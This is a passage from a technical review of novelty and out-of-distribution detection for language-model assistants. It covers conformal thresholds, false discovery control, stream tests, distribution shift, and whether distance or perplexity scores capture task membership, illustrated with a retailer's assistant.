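Two remedies that use only known data gave mixed results. The first flags a text if its distance is uncommon among known texts, whether small or large, much like the typicality test for generative models. It raised the AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.468 to 0.502 but lowered it on spam from 0.831 to 0.691. The second rescales each centred feature vector to length one before computing the distance. It raised the AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.467 to 0.521, but the interval still included chance (0.5).

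### Checks for an operator

An operator with some labelled novel examples can first check whether token count alone separates them from familiar inputs. If it does, the operator needs to test the detector again on texts of similar length. The retailer should run this check because a customer describing symptoms may write more than one asking about a parcel. Texts of similar length can still differ in source or style. In the jailbreak data, for example, the harmless and harmful prompts came from different places.

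Length can also change the false alarm rate for ordinary inputs. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied detectors of AI-written text that average a score over tokens. These averages vary more in short texts, so more human texts can cross the threshold by chance. With thresholds set to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, a detector called Binoculars flagged 29% of human texts at 10 tokens. Another detector, based on average likelihood, flagged only 1% because its typical score also shifted with length.

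Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false alarm rate back to about 5% for both detectors. But short texts still contain less information, and Binoculars caught only 11% of AI-written texts at 10 tokens, compared with 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore recommend giving no verdict when a text is too short. The retailer could likewise group its calibration requests by length and look for length ranges where the detector flags too many requests or catches too few novel ones.

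The operator should also fix the direction of the score beforehand and compute the AUROC separately for each kind of novel input. A single average could look good because several kinds are easy to detect, even if another kind tends to score as less novel than the known data. That kind would have an AUROC below 0.5, and comparing its centre and spread with those of the known data may show why. A classifier trained on labelled examples can then show whether the features contain enough information to be worth keeping.

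These checks cover only the kinds of novel input the operator has collected. To find others, a person can regularly read a random sample of the requests the detector accepts, including some with the lowest scores. Reviewing only flagged requests would tend to miss a reversed group, because its members are more likely to get the lowest scores.

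## Can a threshold set before deployment be trusted afterwards?

Even a score that ranks novel inputs correctly needs a threshold, and AUROC can't be used to set one because it depends only on the order of the scores. A high AUROC also doesn't show that a useful threshold exists. Suppose 90 of 100 known requests score 1, the other 10 score 10, and every novel request scores 5. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of the known requests must be at least 10, so it misses every novel one. Li and colleagues found a similar result in one SCOPE test, where a Mahalanobis distance with an AUROC of 0.84 detected no novel inputs at the threshold for 5% false alarms.

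### A threshold from ranks

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that sets thresholds by ranking scores, without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the calibration scores and $s$ the score of a new input. The new input's conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and the detector flags the input if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the target false alarm rate.

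With 19 calibration requests, a new request that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/20, or 5%. If the new request is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it ranks first one time in 20. In general, with $n$ calibration requests, $p \le \alpha$ only if the new request ranks among the top $\alpha(n+1)$ of the $n+1$ scores, and an ordinary request does so with probability at most $\alpha$. Tied scores raise the p-value, so they can only reduce false alarms.

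The places are equally likely only if the inputs are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new one is equally probable. If someone shuffled them together, nothing about them would help identify the new one. A random sample of March's ordinary requests would be exchangeable with another ordinary request from March, but perhaps not with one from the Christmas rush.

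This argument limits the rate of false alarms but doesn't guarantee any rate of detection, because it involves only ordinary inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would also meet the 5% target, but it would detect only 5% of novel inputs. The p-value is not the probability that an input is ordinary, which would also depend on how common novel inputs are and how they score.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the detector flags any input that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. If scores never tie, the false alarm rate from one set follows a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 951. Its mean is 5.0% and its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, and nearly half of all calibration sets produce a rate above the target. The retailer draws one set and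 keeps the resulting threshold until it recalibrates, whether the false alarm rate is above or below the target. With only 100 calibration inputs, the standard deviation of the rate is 2.1 points.

A stricter threshold, set at the 39th-highest calibration score instead of the 50th, keeps the actual false-alarm rate at or below 5% for about 95% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 3.9%, but the detector also catches fewer novel inputs.

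### What happens when scores tie

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal thresholds on phishing and spam classifiers in *ConformalGuard*. The classifiers were a fine-tuned BERT and two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they prompted for a probability. These scores come from the models' outputs, but the calibration works the same way for internal vectors. The target was to flag 1% of legitimate emails. The table compares a conformal threshold with one tuned on validation data.

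| Classifier | False alarms, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Detection, tuned | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so thousands of emails tied, and a threshold can't separate emails with the same score. For GPT-4o, the threshold could flag either 0.1% or 1.5% of legitimate emails, and the conformal rule required the lower rate. Averaging three varied answers from GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms.

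The tuned threshold's 4.0% for Claude is too far from the target to be sampling error, since the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails. The tuning probably let a group of tied scores push the rate past the 1% limit. With BERT, whose scores rarely tied, the two methods barely differed. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that ties need careful handling than that conformal thresholds are much better in general. Ties can also affect internal detectors if their scores take only a few values.

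### Fixing the score before calibration

The ranking argument also requires the operator to choose a score before using the calibration set. Suppose the retailer computes a 5% threshold for each of 20 layers from the same 1,000 requests, then picks the layer that catches the most examples of novel requests. If the layers are equally good, the chosen layer will tend to have a threshold that is too low by chance, so it will also flag more ordinary requests. If the layers' scores were independent and the retailer happened to pick the layer with the highest false alarm rate, that rate would average about 6.3%. Scores from real layers are correlated, which would reduce the excess over 5%, but the guarantee no longer holds.

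SCOPE avoids this by choosing the layer on separate development data that includes some novel examples, and freezing that choice before calibration. Gupta and colleagues avoid the choice by combining several layers in a way designed to preserve the limit on false alarms. The same rule applies to smaller decisions, such as how many directions a Mahalanobis distance should use or how to rescale the vectors. If an operator changes any of these after seeing the calibration results, they need fresh calibration data for the new score.

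### An average can hide a badly treated group

A detector can meet a 5% target overall while flagging some customers' ordinary requests far more often than others'. If 90% of ordinary requests are in English and the detector flags 2% of them, it can flag 32% of the rest and still average 5%. Feng and colleagues' safety monitor flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations, which shows how large such a difference can be. Bista and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not guarantee fairness between groups.

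The operator can set a separate threshold for each group. The ranking argument then applies within each group, but small groups get imprecise thresholds. With 50 calibration requests and a 5% target, the detector flags any request that scores above the second-highest calibration score. Across calibration samples, the false alarm rate averages 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The operator also has to know the groups in advance, and equal false alarm rates don't guarantee equal detection rates. If ordinary requests in one language have widely spread scores, that language's threshold will be high and more of its novel requests will go undetected.

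### Why most flags can be false

Even if the false alarm rate stays exactly on target, false alarms can overwhelm the people who review flagged requests. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are novel, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It correctly flags 900 novel requests and wrongly flags 49,950 ordinary ones, so about one flag in 56 is correct.

If the detection rate stayed the same, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so the retailer would need at least 1,109 calibration requests before any request could get a p-value that low, and many more to set the threshold precisely. The stricter threshold would probably also miss more novel requests.

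Bista and colleagues reduce the harm from false flags by matching the action to the p-value. Emails with a p-value above 0.10 pass without review. Emails with lower values go to an analyst, and those with still lower values go to a specialist. The system blocks an email automatically only at 0.005 or below, so on average it blocks at most 0.5% of legitimate emails, and staff can reverse the block. The retailer could similarly ask a customer to clarify a mildly unusual request and refuse only the most unusual ones.

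### Limiting false flags in a batch

An operator who reviews requests in batches can limit the share of flags that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of $m$ inputs and a target share $q$, it has three steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each input and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$.
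3. Flag the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

Among $m$ inputs, a cut-off of $t$ wrongly flags at most about $mt$, so if it flags $k$ inputs, the false share is roughly $mt/k$ or less. The procedure picks the most lenient cut-off that keeps this estimate within the target. Suppose ten requests have p-values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.25 and five higher values, with a target of 20%. The fourth value is below its limit of 0.08, but the fifth is above its limit of 0.10, and the remaining five also exceed theirs. The procedure therefore flags the first four requests, with an estimated 0.7 false flags among them.

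The original proof assumes independent p-values, but those in a batch share a calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch tends to be too small. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove that the procedure remains valid under this dependence. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets and batches, in which a batch with no flags counts as having no false ones.

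Other ways of combining p-values do produce too many false alarms when the p-values share a calibration set. Fisher's method, for example, tests whether a batch contains anything novel by adding up the logarithms of its p-values. For a large batch of $m$ inputs and $n$ calibration inputs, sharing the calibration set makes the standard deviation of that sum about $\sqrt{1+m/n}$ times what it would be if the p-values were independent. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the factor is 2, and a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5%.

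Rare novel requests are also a problem when checking in batches. Suppose the retailer checks 10,000 requests, ten of them novel, with 1,000 calibration requests and a target of 20%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 50 requests outscore the whole calibration set. About ten ordinary requests will do so by chance, so even if all ten novel ones do too, the total is only about 20. The procedure will therefore usually flag nothing, which meets the target but misses every novel request. The retailer would need about 50,000 calibration requests before a single extreme request could trigger a flag.

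When an input is unusual only in context, comparing it with data from similar contexts can make detection more sensitive. For example, 500 bicycle rentals in an hour might be normal at 8 a.m. but strange at 3 a.m. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, 2026) give more weight to data from similar contexts when they score an input. This leaves fewer relevant calibration examples, so they also use the rest of the batch, with weights that reduce the influence of its novel members. They then rank the adjusted scores against the calibration set to get p-values.

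Their simulations used 500 calibration inputs and batches of 1,000, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. As novel inputs rose from 10% to 20% of the batch, the share of them detected rose from 11.9% to 66.8%, and the false discovery rate rose from 8.0% to 14.2%. A repeat of the comparison gave detection rates of 11.6% and 75.5%, against 6.9% and 56.7% for ordinary conformal p-values. The method therefore found more novel inputs than the standard one but depended just as much on their being common. Even at 10% of the batch, they were at least a hundred times as common as in the retailer's example.

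These were simulated tables with a few numerical variables, so the results may not carry over to vectors with thousands of dimensions. Wu and colleagues also note that kernel methods like theirs work less well in many dimensions. They found that tuning by picking the setting that flags the most inputs can push the share of false flags above the target, the same danger that arises with layers. Their final procedure chooses the setting in a way that preserves the guarantee.

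### Testing a stream of requests

If the retailer expects 5% of ordinary requests to trigger a flag but sees 15% flagged over a week, something has probably changed, even if nobody can tell which flags are correct. SCOPE includes a test for such a change, which the operator can check after every request. The test compares a baseline flag rate $b$ with a higher alternative $a$ by updating a measure of evidence $E$, which starts at 1. Each flag multiplies $E$ by $a/b$, and each pass multiplies it by $(1-a)/(1-b)$.

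With a 5% baseline and a 20% alternative, a flag multiplies the evidence by 4 and a pass by 0.84. If each request has a 5% chance of a flag, the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times \frac{0.20}{0.05} + 0.95 \times \frac{0.80}{0.95} = 0.20 + 0.80 = 1$$

and at lower flag rates it is below 1. The evidence then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that is at best fair. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20, the average holding at any later time is still at most 1, so the chance of having reached 20 can't exceed 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the operator looks. Certification at the 5% level therefore requires evidence of 20. Three flags in a row are enough, since they bring it to 64. So are five flags in 20 requests, in any order, which bring it to about 78.

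The certificate applies to the stream as a whole, so any of those five flags could be a false alarm. The test also doesn't show whether flags have become more common because of novel requests or because ordinary requests have changed.

The test is also insensitive to small changes. With these settings, the evidence tends to shrink unless the detector flags more than about 11% of requests. A detector that catches 90% of novel requests reaches that rate only when about 7% of all requests are novel. The retailer's one novel request in a thousand would raise the flag rate only from 5% to 5.085%, a change the test has almost no chance of detecting. Li and colleagues used a 30% alternative and a 1% level, which requires evidence of 100. With their settings, the evidence tends to shrink unless the flag rate exceeds about 15%.

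A long quiet period makes the test slow to react. After 1,000 requests at the 5% baseline, the evidence will typically have shrunk so far that the test would need about 700 more requests to certify a jump to a 20% flag rate, compared with about 20 from a fresh start. The retailer could restart the test each day, but each restart adds another chance, of up to 5%, that the test issues a false certificate.

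The baseline is a weaker point because Ville's inequality requires the actual flag rate for ordinary requests to be at most $b$, whereas conformal calibration controls that rate only on average over calibration sets. SCOPE allows for the size of the calibration set by adding $1/(n+1)$ to the target, but with 1,000 calibration requests this adds only 0.1 percentage points, much less than the standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the actual rate were 6.4%, the limit on false certificates would rise from 5% to about 12%. A baseline of 6.5% would cover this case but slightly reduce sensitivity.

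### When ordinary traffic changes

Neither the threshold nor the stream test accounts for a change in ordinary requests. Suppose the retailer starts selling garden furniture, and questions about it make up 3% of ordinary requests. If the detector flags all of them, its false alarm rate rises from 5% to nearly 8%. More generally, Bista and colleagues note that the rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between old and new ordinary inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. In the furniture example $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.03, but an operator seldom knows its value.

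Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection, Enron, and applied it to another, SpamAssassin. With a target of 1%, the false alarm rate was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o reached 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin and applied to Enron, while Claude stayed within the target in both directions. BERT and GPT-4o exceeded the target only modestly, but an operator could not have told from the calibration data which classifier would exceed it.

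The same issue arises when robots take on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a failure monitor calibrated on successful runs of familiar tasks, and states that exchangeability holds only approximately on unseen tasks. This caveat does not quantify the extra false alarms.

After a model update, old and new scores are no longer comparable, even if customers' requests stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) explains why, since it requires the model's outputs to be exchangeable along with the inputs and labels. A detector that reads hidden states has the same problem because a new model or system prompt can change every vector. Bista and colleagues recommend scoring fresh legitimate examples and recalibrating after any such change.

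The detector's decisions can also change the traffic. A customer whose medical question is refused may rephrase it until it passes. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 41% of the time. Ordinary customers may also resend refused requests, adding more high-scoring inputs to the traffic. Li and colleagues tested SCOPE on stored requests in shuffled order and list adaptive traffic and feedback from routing as open problems.

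Feedback does the most damage if the retailer recalibrates only on requests that the detector accepted. The first threshold removes the top 5% of ordinary requests from the next calibration set. A new threshold set to flag 5% of the rest would then flag 9.75% of all ordinary requests. After ten such recalibrations, the detector would flag 43%, although each one appeared to meet the 5% target. Recalibration therefore needs a sample of all requests, including flagged ones that a person has confirmed as ordinary.

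### Recalibrating with human labels

Human labels can do something that known data alone cannot, which is to put a limit on missed novel inputs. This matters because a threshold that accepts 95% of known images may accept most novel ones too. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, put the share of novel images accepted on the OpenOOD benchmark at between 60% and 96%. (They call this share the false positive rate.)

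One system starts by sending every input to an expert. Once the expert has identified enough novel inputs, the system sets the most lenient threshold that will, with high confidence, miss no more than, say, 5% of novel inputs. From then on, the expert labels every flagged input and a small random share of accepted ones, because the system would otherwise have no record of the novel inputs it missed. If that share is one in ten, each novel input found among the accepted ones counts as ten.

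The guarantee assumes that the kinds of novel input don't change, and it needs many examples. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 18,000 novel inputs before the system can accept anything at a 5% limit. If one request in a thousand is novel, people would have to label about 18 million requests to find that many. The formula is conservative, but the guarantee still suits a hospital department that sees many unfamiliar scans better than it suits the retailer.

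*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the labels to retrain the score as well as to move the threshold. Retraining can improve detection of the kinds of novel input that actually arrive, but each new score needs its own calibration, so the proof counts only labels collected after the current score was trained. When the novel inputs change, the system may exceed its limit on misses until it has adapted.

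An operator who tests one fixed threshold needs far fewer labels to establish a limit on misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests each candidate threshold for a robot monitor against targets for both false alarms and detection, and abstains if none passes. The retailer would need 29 labelled novel requests, all caught by the detector, to show with 95% confidence that a threshold detects at least 90% of such requests, because $0.9^{29}$ is just below 0.05. The result would apply only to requests drawn from the same mixture as those 29.

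Unlabelled novel inputs in the calibration set cause a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose the retailer calibrates on 1,000 recent requests for a 1% false alarm rate, and the 50 highest-scoring ones are novel. The threshold is the tenth-highest score, which belongs to a novel request, so the detector would miss most novel requests of the same kind. The retailer could mistake the low false alarm rate for success.

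*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this effect with CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other image collections as the novel data. The detector used features from a ResNet-18 classifier. The table gives averages for a 1% target when 5% of the calibration images were novel. Detection is shown relative to the contaminated set.

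| Calibration set | False alarm rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest-scoring 5% removed without labels | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Novel images among the 50 highest scores removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All novel images removed | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Removing the highest scores without checking them also removed unusual known images, which lowered the threshold too far and raised the false alarm rate to more than three times the target. Fifty human labels recovered most of the lost detection while keeping false alarms within the target. Using the same 50 labels on a random sample was useless here, because a calibration set of at most 50 images can't produce a p-value of 1% or less.

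Labelling the highest-scoring requests works only if novel inputs tend to score high. It would miss a group like the hateful tweets Saghir studied, which tended to score lower than ordinary tweets. A random sample of the remaining calibration requests could reveal such a group.

Adding wrongly labelled inputs to the reference set can do more harm than leaving them in the calibration set, because it changes which inputs score as ordinary. Feng and colleagues removed most of the false alarms on Swahili by adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set. Twenty medical questions could similarly stop the retailer's detector from flagging most medical questions, if reviewers approved them because the assistant's answers looked sensible. Reviewers should judge whether each request belongs to the service, and the retailer should keep the rejected requests to test every new threshold.

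## Do the scores flag the differences that matter?

A refund request written in verse may have an internal vector far from those of the retailer's other refund requests. A vector mixes information about a message's topic, intent, wording and format, and a distance adds up the differences in all of them. The retailer mainly cares about topic and intent, which determine whether a request belongs to the service.

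One view is that any departure from the reference set deserves a flag, since nobody has checked how the model handles it. The opposing view is that if a detector keeps flagging harmless changes in wording, the operator will raise the threshold or ignore the flags, and so miss requests that are outside the service. This is a practical version of the objection that distance measures how unusual a vector is, not whether the input is novel.

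### Six boundaries and seven language models

The SCOPE experiments test several of these differences separately. Li and colleagues used seven language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral, OLMo 2, Falcon and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They defined six boundaries between known inputs and inputs to test. At two of them, an operator would probably want the tested inputs to pass. One set contains bank requests that another model reworded without changing the intent, and the other is more data of the known kind.

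The main detector is a linear readout, a simple classifier trained on labelled vectors of known inputs and some novel ones. It separated film reviews from text in a translation collection almost perfectly on all seven models, and it separated travel requests from banking requests well on most of them. It did much worse at separating bank requests with different intents. It was close to chance at separating film reviews from more film reviews, as it should be. Larger Qwen2.5 models generally separated known from novel inputs better than smaller ones.

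Li and colleagues then kept the layer fixed at each boundary and changed only the score. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with the linear readout. "Flagged" is the share of tested inputs that scored above a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate.

| Known inputs | Tested inputs | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis flagged | Linear AUROC | Linear flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation text | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
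| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from another task | 0.84 | 0% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.99 | 92% | 0.98 | 94% |
| Bank requests, 38 intents | Bank requests, other 39 intents | 0.70 | 18% | 0.45 | 4% |
| Bank requests, 38 intents | Paraphrases of the same intents | 1.00 | 100% | 0.60 | 13% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 5% | 0.50 | 6% |

The Mahalanobis distance flagged every harmless paraphrase but only 18% of the requests with the wrong intent. Other distance-based scores had the same problem. The k-nearest-neighbour distance flagged 73% of the paraphrases and 9% of the wrong-intent requests, and a score based on the main directions of variation flagged 89% of the paraphrases and 12% of the wrong-intent requests.

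Moving the threshold would not help. If the two tests used the same layer and threshold, at least 82% of the wrong-intent requests scored lower than every paraphrase, so the AUROC for ranking wrong-intent requests above paraphrases could be no higher than about 0.18. Li and colleagues may have used different layers for the two tests, because they selected them with different development data, but the gap is large.

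Suppose the retailer's detector behaved this way on 1,000 requests, of which 10 were outside the service's scope and 100 were ordinary requests that customers had polished with an AI writing tool. The detector would flag all 100 polished requests, about 45 of the other ordinary ones, and about two of the 10 it was meant to catch.

The paraphrase result may be an extreme case. Qwen2.5-14B wrote all 500 paraphrases, so they probably share a style that real customers' rewordings would not, and the distance may partly detect that style. The linear readout flagged paraphrases less often and passed most of them, but it also passed 96% of the requests with the wrong intent, so its lower rate does not show that it had learned to ignore wording and respond to intent.

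### Why the linear readout has two very different results

In a separate comparison of detectors, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.958 for the linear readout on Banking77, but it scores 0.45 on the same collection of bank requests in the table above. They don't explain the difference. The 0.958 comes from Llama 2 alone, and they don't describe the novel examples behind it. For the 0.45, they describe the 39 novel intents but don't name the language model.

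The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.67 in the first comparison and 0.70 in the second, so the bank requests were probably about equally hard to separate in both. Unlike the linear readout, the distance is fitted without novel examples, so the most likely explanation is that the readout was fitted on different novel examples in the two comparisons.

For the intent test, where the readout scored 0.45, the paper lists the novel training examples as Banking77 requests from outside the service. The 38 known intents and 39 novel ones make up all 77, so those examples must come from the same 39 intents as the test, and a readout trained on them should do better than chance. For the paraphrase test, the paper lists newsgroup posts instead. Training a readout to tell bank requests from newsgroup posts would do little to teach it to separate one bank intent from another, which would fit a score near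 0.5. Li and colleagues do not say that they used newsgroup posts for the intent test, so the cause of the low score remains uncertain.

An operator shouldn't treat either number as the expected performance of a linear readout. The higher one suggests that a model's vectors can contain enough information to separate closely related intents, given suitable labelled examples. The lower one shows that a readout can fail even when its training data includes novel examples.

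### Task form and unanswerable questions

An operator might also want to flag questions that have no answer, because language models often invent one. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) tests whether distance can detect these questions before the model starts to write. Du paired answerable questions with similar unanswerable ones, such as the next prime number after 29 and the next prime after the largest prime. Other pairs concerned facts (the capital of France now or in 2050) and short Python expressions.

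Du scored each prompt by averaging its token vectors at the last layer, subtracting the mean over all prompts in the experiment, and measuring the cosine distance to the centroid of the answerable prompts. The vectors varied mainly with the form of the task. Maths, factual and Python questions occupied separate regions in all three models tested (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters).

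The results differed within each form. The p-values come from a test that shuffles the labels "answerable" and "unanswerable" and recomputes the centroid each time. A small p-value means that shuffling rarely produced a gap in distance as large as the observed one.

| Form | Pairs | AUROC, three models | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | below 0.0001 |
| Python | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.008–0.155 |
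| Facts | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.36–0.57 |

An AUROC of about 0.7 on facts looks like a weak signal, but it may come from the method. The answerable prompts helped to determine the centroid, which pulls it towards them. Suppose each vector has length one and combines a part shared by all factual questions, with squared length $a$, and an individual part unrelated to the others. With $n$ questions in the centroid, the cosine similarity to it is

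$$\sqrt{a+\frac{1-a}{n}} \ \text{ for those questions, and } \ \frac{a}{\sqrt{a+\frac{1-a}{n}}} \ \text{ for a new one of the same kind.}$$

On Llama, the ten answerable factual questions had an average distance of 0.33. This implies that $a$ is about 0.39, so new questions of the same kind would have a distance of about 0.42. The unanswerable ones averaged 0.41, so being unanswerable may have made no difference. For maths, the same calculation predicts a distance of 0.73 for new questions, but the unanswerable ones averaged 1.055, which is much too large to explain in the same way.

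Du argues that ten pairs were enough to find an effect on facts because ten had been enough in maths. That shows only that the test could find an effect as large as the one in maths. There could still be a smaller effect, or one that would show up only at another layer or with another score.

Even in maths, the distance may be sensitive to unusual wording. Asking for 17 times the current number of Jupiter's moons changes the question's topic and length as well as whether it has a fixed answer. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable maths questions were closer to the factual centroid than to the maths centroid. Many of these mentioned infinite or extreme objects, such as the last Fibonacci number. Du acknowledges that odd wording could explain some of the result.

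A large distance also did not determine how the model behaved. The question about the prime after the largest prime, and another asking for the value of π for a square, had very large distances in both Llama and Qwen. Qwen correctly treated both as undefined, while Llama invented answers. An operator who wants to prevent bad answers would need to check each model's answers separately, even if the distances agree.

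### The subject can hide the difference of interest

Mixing subjects can hide a signal that is clear within one of them. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 prewritten right and wrong answers to multiplication problems, questions about historical dates and word-counting tasks. One of the paper's scores, the hidden score, measures the volume an answer's token vectors span. For large errors, it had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication alone but only 0.57 on all three subjects together, because it varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Both figures are for the best layer, so they are somewhat optimistic.

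To remove the effect of the subject, Yeats and colleagues compared each answer with six altered versions of itself, made by adding or subtracting a small number. They subtracted the altered versions' average score from the answer's score, then divided by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores. If an answer scores 4 and its altered versions average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is −2. An answer in another subject that scores 14 also gets −2 if its altered versions average 15 with the same standard deviation. With all three subjects mixed, this adjustment raised the hidden score's AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96.

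That correction works because we already know that the number in the answer is the difference that matters. A retailer has no equally simple way to change a request's intent. The experiment concerns wrong answers rather than novel inputs, but the same difficulty arises when a detector's reference set covers several subjects.

The choice of score also affected which faults were detected. On answers that repeated themselves with contradictory numbers, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked them as better than correct answers. Matrix entropy, a score that measures how evenly the variation spreads over directions, detected those answers perfectly. On answers that were cut off, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.83 and matrix entropy only 0.39.

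### Typing errors can matter too

A customer who mistypes a question about a return still wants to return something, so the typos are harmless if we judge inputs only by intent. But they may make the model's answer worse.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, studied typing errors with sparse autoencoders, which CAPS also uses. They trained a small language model on simple children's stories that contained no typing errors, then added errors to new stories. When every word had one, nearly 30% more of the autoencoder's learned directions, or features, became active in one of the middle layers. Their novelty score combines how badly the autoencoder rebuilds a vector $x$ with how rare its active features are:

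$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt vector, $s$ is the median rebuilding error on training data, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples where it is active. A feature with a strength of 1 adds 4.6 to the score if it is active in 1% of training examples, and 1.4 if it is active in 20%.

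This score had an AUROC of 0.82 when 20% of words contained errors and 0.999 when 80% did. The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.98. Spelling errors therefore strongly affect both scores in a model trained only on clean text. Mistyped stories also scored higher in Llama 3.1, which was probably trained on text with many typing errors, but their scores overlapped more with those of clean stories.

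The same score responds to style. Clean children's stories averaged 528, modern poems 558 and Shakespeare 600. Children's stories with errors in half their words averaged 569, which makes them more novel than modern poems by this measure. An operator can't tell from the score alone whether the spelling or the style has changed.

Suresh and colleagues also found that typing errors reduce accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Errors in 5% of the words in each question cut Llama 3.1's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. They cut the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, from 91.3% to 86.5%. Models may have memorised some MMLU questions, and errors could make those questions harder to recognise. The loss was smaller on a version of the test designed to avoid this problem, where errors in 75% of words cut Llama's accuracy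 only from 53.7% to 46.3%.

These results support the view that a change in wording can deserve attention even if the intent stays the same. But they show only that average novelty and average error both rise with the number of typing errors. Before using the score to decide which mistyped requests to send to a person, the retailer would need to test whether the questions with the highest scores are the ones the model gets wrong.

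### Fluency and belonging to the task

A language model's perplexity measures how predictable it finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. High perplexity can suggest that a text is unlike the model's training data, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it to measure how far a reworded statement departs from that data. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences appeared in the training data.

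However, an assistant's task is usually much narrower than the language model's training data. Tabares Montilla (2026), *The Geometric Blind Spot of Perplexity*, used maths problems as the known task and tested five other kinds of text, including computer code. Llama 3 assigned the code a slightly lower perplexity than the maths (2.57 against 2.76), so treating high perplexity as the sign of novelty gave an AUROC of only 0.35 on code. With Mistral, the AUROC on code was 0.15. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.00 on all five kinds of text with both models.

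Perplexity fails here because it measures how well the model predicts the text, while the distance measures how far the text is from examples of the task. Perplexity misses the retailer's medical question because the question is fluent, and it may flag a badly typed question about a return, even though that question belongs to the task. An operator who records both measures separately can at least tell these cases apart, but a single combined score would hide the difference.

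Still, code differs from maths problems in format as well as in task, so a perfect AUROC doesn't show that distance measures task membership in general. The SCOPE test on bank intents is harder because both groups have the same format, and the distance scored only 0.70 there. Perplexity isn't a reliable guide to answer quality either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that the rank correlation between perplexity and human ratings of summaries fell from 0.26 on familiar news articles to 0.07 on an unfamiliar collection.

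Tabares Montilla also released a package, GeoOD, that turns the method into a detector. It compares new texts with reference texts that the operator supplies to represent the task. Its documentation recommends at least 50 reference texts. Even the few hundred answers used for the TV score were too few for its covariance matrix, and 50 texts will probably miss much of the ordinary variation in how customers write.

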